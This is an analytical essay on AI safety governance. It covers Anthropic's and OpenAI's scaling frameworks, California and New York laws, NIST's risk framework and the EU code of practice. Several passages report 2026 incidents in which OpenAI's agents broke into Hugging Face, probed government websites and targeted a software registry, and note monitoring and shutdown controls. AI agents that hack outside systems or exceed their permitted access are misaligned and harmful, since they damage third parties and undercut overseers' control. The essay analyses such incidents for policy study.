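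The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people behind the change replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter objected that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did.

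The Seoul commitments support both sides of the argument. Anthropic promised in them not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks within its thresholds. But they also let companies change their approach if they publicly explained why, and Anthropic explained its change at length.

The rewrite added some commitments as well as removing others. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and in some cases it must have outside experts review the reports. A later version gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. This mix of changes may explain why the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's framework a better grade in July while telling the company to restore its promise to pause.

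OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. Under the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly. The framework also lets OpenAI's leaders reject the recommendations of internal safety advisers, with a board committee overseeing the decision.

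### Thresholds and incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI slowed or paused its work several times in 2026, which makes it possible to compare the effect of its framework with the effect of things going wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | A model built for long tasks misbehaved during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed | Paused staff access and wrote new tests |
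| 7 August | Tests could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest threshold for hacking | Slowed Astra's development and tightened security |
| 18 August | OpenAI responded to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and to the evidence about Astra | Paused some training, expanded monitoring and began rewriting its framework |
| 20 September | Its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |

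The slowdown on 7 August is the clearest case of a framework working as intended. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, while a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development. A model is rated Critical for hacking if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

After testing Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model was at this level, and it stopped internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The framework required the stoppage, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed the rating and wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It began releasing Astra in early September.

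Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) attributes the pause in training to the attack and the security restrictions to the evidence about Astra. But OpenAI judged that evidence soon after accidentally attacking another company, and may have read its own rules more strictly than it would have a few months earlier. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to add safeguards despite ambiguous tests suggests that a framework can lead a company to act cautiously without such an incident.

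The other three responses followed incidents that the framework had done little to prevent. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the framework had not required Critical-level safeguards while the company was developing the models behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the document dated back to 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

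The September pause was the second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now thought developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

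By 18 November, OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety cases as part of the company's process and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Aviation and nuclear power already used safety cases, Anthropic had borrowed from the method in its 2024 revision, and Google DeepMind's framework mentioned them. OpenAI could have adopted them at any time in the previous two years, but it did so only after its agents had got out of control. OpenAI seems to have acted because of those incidents, and the published frameworks probably made it easier to decide what to do.

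Incidents don't fully explain the pauses either, because Anthropic's models also got into outside systems during tests that summer and Anthropic didn't pause. It argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to look responsible, and by then both had legal duties in California.

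### California and New York make frameworks compulsory

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the news site TensorFeed. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must then follow that framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

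New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar requirements for large developers and takes effect in January 2027. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

Legislators in both states built on companies' existing safety frameworks. Anthropic counts this as a success, since it had hoped its policy would influence the law. GovAI also describes these frameworks as a foundation for both Acts and for the EU's AI Act.

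The laws improve on the Seoul commitments. A covered company must publish a framework, which six Seoul signatories failed to do. SB 53 also requires it to publish and justify material changes, so it can't quietly weaken its framework. Zhu found that developers often failed to identify such changes. And a state attorney general can now sue a company for violating its own framework.

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. The law seems to have led companies to write more complete documents. It is harder to say whether it also led to better tests, because the companies were also dealing with more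 capable models and public incidents.

Companies still make the most important decisions. They choose their thresholds, tests and safeguards, and decide whether to release a model. A legal duty to keep their promises may encourage them to make weaker ones. A company that promises to pause when a model reaches a certain score can be fined if it doesn't, but it would be very hard to show that a company had broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures."

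Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated their legal compliance documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May to describe how its practices fit the new laws. Practices that go beyond the law stay in its Preparedness Framework. The separation may only be for clarity, since the laws use their own definitions of risk. It could also let a company argue that its most ambitious promises are not part of the framework it must legally follow, though a court might disagree.

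The $1 million fine is also small. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where the heaviest duties apply, and a smaller share for larger developers. A public lawsuit over a broken safety promise would probably worry them more, especially if they were about to sell shares.

No fine or court ruling under either Act seems to be public yet, and New York's hasn't taken effect. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as violating a framework is legally unclear. A first case would have to settle, for example, whether writing "we may pause" commits a company to anything.

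The state laws also leave Anthropic's competition problem unsolved, because each developer still writes its own rules. OpenAI has reached a similar view. In September, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds that every developer would have to meet before building more capable models, arguing that a company holding back alone can lose ground (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't yet specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check.

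## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but thousands use AI for ordinary purposes, such as deciding who gets a loan. The main US government guidance for them is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress hasn't given NIST the power to license AI systems or to inspect or fine the companies that use them, so a company can ignore the framework without facing any penalty from NIST.

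Following the framework can still help a company in court. Colorado in 2024 and Texas in 2025 passed AI laws that offered some protection to companies that followed the framework or a similar one. Colorado has since repealed its law, which never took effect.

### How NIST wrote it

Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law. NIST asked the public for information, held a workshop in October 2021 and published a concept paper that December (NIST, 2021). A first draft followed in March 2022 and a second in August. According to NIST, the drafts drew about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. The final version came out on 26 January 2023, after 18 months of work.

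NIST's process was far more open than the one behind the White House accord of September 2026, which seems to have taken about a week. NIST also published the comments, so anyone can check which suggestions reached the final text. But a large technology company can pay someone to comment on every draft, while a person whose loan application an algorithm rejected probably won't know a draft exists.

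NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies or industries through supplements called profiles. The generative AI profile, released in July 2024, covers risks such as confident false answers and help with making weapons. NIST accepted comments on a preliminary draft profile on AI and cybersecurity until January 2026. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

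The main text is changing too. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026 the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still carried a notice that a revision was in progress. So a president can order changes to nonbinding guidance without repeating the long consultation that produced it.

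### The four functions, applied to a lender

The framework's core has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a particular AI system. Suppose an online lender wants a machine-learning model to decide who gets a personal loan.

Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) describes the govern function as the foundation for the other functions. The lender would make an executive responsible for the model, train the staff who use it, and decide how much risk to accept and who can stop a launch. NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to the lender and doesn't specify how much authority the head of risk should have over the head of sales.

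Under the map function, the lender would write down what the model is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong. It might notice that its training data include few young borrowers, or that an applicant's postcode can reveal their likely race. The lender decides how hard to look for such problems. One company might interview rejected applicants, and another might hold a one-hour meeting.

Measure means testing for the problems that the lender has identified. In this invented example, it compares two models:

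| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| White applicants approved | 60% | 58% |
| Black applicants approved | 45% | 49% |
| Black approval rate as a share of the white rate | 75% | 84% |

The framework calls for the lender to evaluate fairness and document the results, but it sets no passing threshold. American agencies use 80% as a rough warning threshold for discrimination in hiring. If the lender applied that threshold, only Model B would pass. If it compared only applicants with similar incomes and debts, the gap might shrink and both models might pass. The lender might prefer to know how many rejected applicants would have repaid, but it can't observe that directly because they never got loans.

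Under the manage function, the lender decides whether to launch, what to fix first, how to monitor the model and when to switch it off. It could choose Model B and accept four more defaults per 1,000 loans, or choose Model A and record that the lower losses justified the wider gap. Either way, it could honestly report that it had followed the framework, although discrimination law would still apply to the result.

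The exercise still has some use. A lender that had never compared approval rates would now know about the gap, and its records would show who decided to accept it. But most of the benefit depends on what the lender does with the information.

### Evidence on adoption and effect

On the day of the launch, NIST released statements from organisations that had committed to use or promote the framework. It has since collected examples of use on its website. These statements and examples show that some organisations were interested, but they can't show how common adoption is, because organisations volunteered them.

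Adopters would be hard to count even with a careful survey. NIST doesn't certify or register them, and organisations may apply only some of the framework's categories, as the law firm Wiley points out in *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework*. A lender that only appointed a responsible executive and one that tested every model for a year could both say they use it. Because the framework sets no pass mark, an audit could confirm only that a lender had followed a procedure, as under Responsible Care.

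The pledges and examples don't show that the framework has reduced unfair rejections of borrowers or any other harm from AI. NIST recognised early on that it needed better evidence. Its second draft invited evaluations of the framework's effectiveness, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022), and the final version included plans to develop ways of measuring that effectiveness.

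Lending would be a good place to test the framework's effects. Federal law has long required many mortgage lenders to report their applications, including the applicant's race and the decision. Like the register of toxic releases, these data cover companies whether or not they follow a voluntary standard, so a researcher could compare lenders that adopted the framework with similar ones that didn't. The hard part would be finding out which lenders had adopted it and whether they had put it into practice.

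### How the framework can acquire legal force

Regulators can base binding rules on voluntary guidance. Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022) notes that earlier NIST frameworks served as a basis for regulations such as New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial companies.

Buyers can also make voluntary guidance binding through contracts. The Pentagon, for example, requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's security guidance. A lender that buys a credit model could likewise require the vendor to follow the AI framework. A vendor that then ignored the framework would breach its contract, even though it had broken no law. For a small vendor with one large customer, losing that contract may be more serious than a fine.

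NIST guidance could also gain influence through the courts. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that the cybersecurity profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. If a hacker stole applicants' data through a lender's AI system, the applicants' lawyers could ask why the lender had skipped a precaution NIST recommended. The profile was only a preliminary draft when Crowell & Moring wrote this.

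### The Colorado and Texas safe harbours

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" when AI played a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about loans. Larger companies needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. Whether a programme was reasonable also depended on the company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

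The act used the framework again in a defence against lawsuits by the state's attorney general. Following NIST was never enough on its own. A company had to meet both of these conditions, and had to prove that it had done so:

1. It found and fixed the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review.
2. It otherwise complied with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general had approved.

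The defence didn't apply to anyone else's lawsuit, so a rejected borrower suing under existing discrimination law could ignore it.

A separate exemption for banks shows how awkward it can be to write guidance into law. A bank counted as compliant if examiners supervised it under published "guidance or regulations" whose requirements were at least as strict as Colorado's. But the Federal Reserve had declared in 2021 that guidance imposes no requirements, so it's hard to see how guidance alone could have qualified.

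The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators postponed it to 30 June after companies complained that they weren't ready, according to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024), a page that the AI audit company BABL AI later updated. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the original act as "never implemented".

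The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It doesn't mention NIST, contains no defence for following a framework, and no longer requires a risk management programme. Instead, a lender must tell applicants that it uses automated decision-making and keep records for three years. If the lender turns someone down, it must explain the technology's role within 30 days. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, where that is commercially reasonable. A federal credit notice can replace the state notices if it contains the same information.

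Texas kept its safe harbour, though it is narrow. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a company isn't liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. A company that discovers the violation through testing or a user complaint is protected without following any framework.

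| | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado from January 2027 | Texas since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty of a lender | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Notices, records, corrections and human review | No intentional unlawful discrimination |
| Role of NIST's work | Benchmark for the risk programme and part of a defence | None | Part of one defence |
| Chance to fix a violation | Part of the defence | Usually 60 days after a notice, until 2030 | 60 days after a notice |

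The Texas defence may rarely matter to a lender. The law prohibits only intentional discrimination, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. A company that meant to discriminate would know without an internal review, although a review might catch a rogue employee. Federally insured banks comply with this part of the law by obeying banking law. Other companies already get 60 days to fix a problem before the attorney general can sue. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each that couldn't.

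The generative AI profile is also an odd choice for Texas, because it covers systems that produce text and images, while a credit model produces a score. A lender would do better to rely on NIST's main framework, which should qualify as another recognised one under the law. Because the law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change the conditions of the defence without a vote in Texas.

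Colorado's experience shows the risk of complying early. A lender that spent 2025 building a programme around NIST's framework, partly to earn the defence, won't get it. The work may still help the lender find bad models or satisfy customers, but a company that waited would have saved money and may wait again next time.

Colorado companies have another nonbinding document to interpret. In October 2026 the attorney general issued draft rules for the new act, with a letter promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the promise doesn't bind the attorney general. The Chamber wanted at least a year to comply or, failing that, the promise written into the rules.

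### Box-checking and flexibility

The lender in the example could complete all four functions and still launch the less fair model. Critics of flexible process standards mainly object that they invite this kind of symbolic compliance.

A legal defence based on compliance with the framework can turn it into a checklist. NIST anticipated this problem and stressed that the framework is not a checklist, as the Potomac Officers Club's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* reported. But the framework doesn't define what counts as compliance, so a company that has to prove it "complies" will want a document for every subcategory. A safe harbour can therefore lead more companies to use a framework but make their use of it less meaningful.

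The case for flexibility is that a single standard would be wrong for most users. NIST meant the framework to suit organisations of all sizes and to be "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". A minimum ratio of approval rates might make sense for loans, but it would not apply to a chatbot that summarises medical notes, where invented symptoms are a bigger worry. Even for loans, experts disagree about which measure of fairness to use. A fixed number could also encourage lenders to aim just above it and stop looking for other problems.

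This is a good reason for NIST not to choose one number for everyone, but a weaker reason to let each lender choose its number after seeing the results. A state could require lenders to record their fairness measure and pass mark before testing, and to give both to the attorney general on request. Lenders could still choose a suitable test, but they could no longer adjust the standard to fit the model they wanted to launch.

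Colorado's new rules on human review raise the same issue. Crenshaw argues that the draft is too prescriptive because the act requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override a decision. But the definition also requires the reviewer to consider the available, relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". An employee who approves 500 of the model's rejections a day may have the training and authority but almost certainly isn't reading the applications.

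## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

NIST wrote its framework first, and a few state legislatures later attached legal consequences to it. The EU started with the law. Its AI Act sets out developers' duties in a few paragraphs, and the code of practice explains over many pages how a company can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to meet the duties in the Act.

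### What the Act requires and what signing gains

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that puts one on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on its model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Some of these duties don't apply to free and open-source models.

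Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models from theft.

Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, must encourage codes of practice. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and matters only to a small number of companies.

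A company that signs the code can use it to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will then focus on whether the company follows the code, and will trust the company more because it has been open about its methods. Under the Act, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. But the code is not a full safe harbour, because only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that even a company that follows the copyright chapter could lose in court.

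A company that doesn't sign the code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the code's, so the code serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. The main consequence of not signing is extra scrutiny. The Commission warns that these companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them.

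Signatories can leave at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and companies will have to decide whether to sign each new version.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission published the final code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties began for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to enforce them |
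| 10 August 2026 | Rules on how it evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine took effect |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

Companies had reason to wonder whether these dates would hold, because the EU amended the Act in 2026. The amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on time.

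### How the safety chapter changed between drafts

Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from companies, researchers, campaigners and governments. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Act had called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, so the final version was about two months late.

The list of risks that every developer must examine shrank from six in the first draft to four in the third. The original six were cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, automated research was no longer a separate item, and discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that companies might consider.

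Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The legislators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, that narrowing a law through a code was dangerous and undemocratic. Technology companies, by contrast, had been complaining that the drafts went beyond the Act's requirements.

The final version kept the four mandatory risks but restored part of what the critics wanted. Developers must consider threats to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society when they list risks. A company must include biological weapons in its assessment, but it may still conclude that discrimination by its model isn't a systemic risk.

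The requirement for external evaluation became firmer between the first draft and the final code. Under the first draft, companies would have independent experts assess their models "as appropriate", which left the decision to them. Under the final code, qualified outsiders must evaluate a model before release unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The final code kept this requirement even though Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had criticised the drafts' demands for third-party testing in early 2025, but the two exceptions weaken it considerably. A developer that releases a slightly improved model every few months might often claim the first exception.

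The final text also gives outside researchers protections they had campaigned for since 2024. Companies' terms of use often let them ban anyone who tries to defeat a model's safeguards, even for research. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safety restrictions, unless an equally safe model is already available to them. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith, and must normally let them publish within 30 business days.

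That goes beyond what companies were promising on their own. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored guaranteed evaluators the freedom to publish.

The code is also stricter than the Act on deadlines for incident reports. The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but does not say how many days that allows. The final code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, their rights, property or the environment. The Act already had similar deadlines for high-risk systems, which the drafters could use as a template. The breach category is the most relevant to recent incidents because it includes a model copying its own weights to another computer.

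Much of this reporting goes only to the AI Office. Developers must send it their full, unredacted safety framework within five business days of finalising it, and a report on each model before release. They need to publish summaries only when this would help to reduce risk. Mistral signed the code in 2025, but by July 2026 it hadn't published the framework it had promised in Seoul. If it has a model with systemic risk, it could meet its commitment under the code by sending a framework to the AI Office, and still break its Seoul promise by not publishing one.

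### How much of it companies were already doing

The best evidence on what companies were already doing comes from *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues. For each measure in the third draft's safety section, which contained 16 commitments, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages describing something similar. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

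This weakens the claim that the draft's requirements were impossible to meet, since several competitors had already written that they met many of them. It also limits how much improvement can be credited to the code. Suppose that five of fifteen companies, the ones that train the most capable and dangerous models, already hire outside testers, and that all fifteen do so two years after signing. The code could be responsible for the change at ten companies at most. Average practice would improve a lot, but the most dangerous models would get the same tests as before.

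The study is a generous estimate of existing practice because Stelling and colleagues looked for relevant passages, not proof that a company met the measure, and they said that their report shouldn't be read as a judgement of legal compliance. A company that mentions outside testing in a model card, for example, may have given the testers three days and a restricted version. The five companies also differ from one measure to the next. When Stelling and colleagues later scored frameworks, even the best company got only about a third of the marks. This suggests that companies had written something about most good practices but had described few of them thoroughly, which left more room for improvement than the count of passages implies.

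A code that copies existing practice can also make it harder for the leading developers to retreat from it. Anthropic and OpenAI both let their own safety promises depend on what rivals do, but the code they signed lets a developer proceed only if it has judged the systemic risks to be acceptable, with no general exception for when competitors are careless. However, each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable levels of risk and a safety margin, and the AI Office can read them, but a company could still loosen them and remain within the code.

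### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not on the list.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions overreach. The Commission's response was that xAI must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

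Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also thought it would hold back European companies that build on the most advanced models. Google signed despite similar worries about trade secrets, copyright and slower approvals.

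Kaplan's complaint about scope has some basis, since the Act doesn't mention free access for outside researchers or a five-day deadline for reporting a breach. But any document that turns "assess and mitigate" into instructions has to add something, and a company that dislikes the additions can propose its own. Refusing to sign doesn't seem to reduce legal uncertainty, because Meta still has the same duties and now has to persuade the AI Office that different measures are good enough.

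A company's decision also depends on which chapter would burden it most. The safety chapter resembled promises frontier developers had already made elsewhere, while the copyright chapter commits signatories to respect websites' requests not to be copied and to exclude known piracy sites from their training data. xAI's choice fits this explanation, since it accepted only the safety chapter, the one closest to existing industry practice.

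### What has changed since companies signed

Companies have written more about their safety practices. xAI published its final safety framework in August 2025, weeks after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and later, just before enforcement began, described how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

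These documents are weak evidence of safer conduct. xAI's framework had no capability thresholds, even though the chapter it had agreed to sign calls for measurable levels of risk. The AI Office had said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they didn't implement everything at once, and it couldn't fine anyone for another year. OpenAI's documents also had to satisfy California's SB 53, so how much of the work the EU caused cannot be determined.

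The Future of Life Institute's grades give no evidence that signatories improved their safety frameworks faster than Meta, which did not sign the code. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the grades for Meta's and Anthropic's frameworks rose, while those for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not. A comparison with one non-signatory proves very little, especially as Meta is subject to the same Act and to American state laws.

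The clearest change in conduct is in incident reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and the company reported this to the AI Office as well as to the public. Companies had no comparable EU office to notify before the Act, so in this case the new system led to a kind of report that the earlier pledges had not.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry. The independent security researchers who revealed the incident said the agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted attack. It also hadn't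 reported that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised chat forum.

OpenAI may not have broken any rule, because the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or damage to property, so a model's break-in to a computer may not count if it does little damage. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face break-in but that companies may not have to report future incidents. This is a serious gap, because a regulator can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident.

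Outside access to models has been slow. In September 2026, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) described a long wait for access, although Anthropic had signed every chapter of the code. No developer seems to have publicly attributed a delayed release to the code. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's release in summer 2026, but it did so under its own framework.

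The record on training data is worse, even though developers are legally required to publish a summary of it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many had provided only sketchy summaries or none at all, after a year in which the requirement applied but was not enforced.

### The first enforcement steps

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict a model's access to the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, far more than California's limit of $1 million per violation.

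The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler found the Office very cooperative during the first year, but thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

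Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. These questions follow the safety chapter closely. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

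Companies that signed the code still faced these questions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

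The investigation may depend on whether the Act covers what happened. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model is put on the market, and some lawyers think the AI Office therefore has no authority over such tests. The Commission could cite Article 55 in response, which requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Signatories to the code also commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life. If the lawyers are right, the voluntary code's commitments on testing go beyond what the AI Office can enforce under the Act.

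The AI Office is also small. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They can draw on complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, and on a panel of 60 independent scientists that the Commission appointed in June (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). But they have to check the frameworks and model reports of many of the world's largest developers, each of which can assign more people to write a report than the AI Office has to read it.

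### Industry influence and overreach

Supporters of the code can point to several advantages over a pledge. It covers many of the leading Western developers with one text, and its measures are specific enough that someone can notice when a company ignores them. A regulator sees the unredacted documents and can fine the company. The AI Office has also started to work out what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, a question the White House accord of September 2026 left open. It has published a workshop report on the subject, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

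Civil society critics think companies had too much influence over the code's wording. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers were invited to special workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. The changes between drafts only partly support this charge. Discrimination was dropped from the mandatory list, as campaigners had feared, but the rules on external evaluation became firmer despite Google's objections. Companies may have had more success in keeping the right to set their own thresholds, which every version gave them.

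European companies, as well as American ones, complained of overreach. In July 2025, dozens of chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone major parts of the AI Act for two years. Their letter was about the whole Act. Mistral signed the code soon afterwards, so its leaders seem to have found the code more acceptable than the law's timetable.

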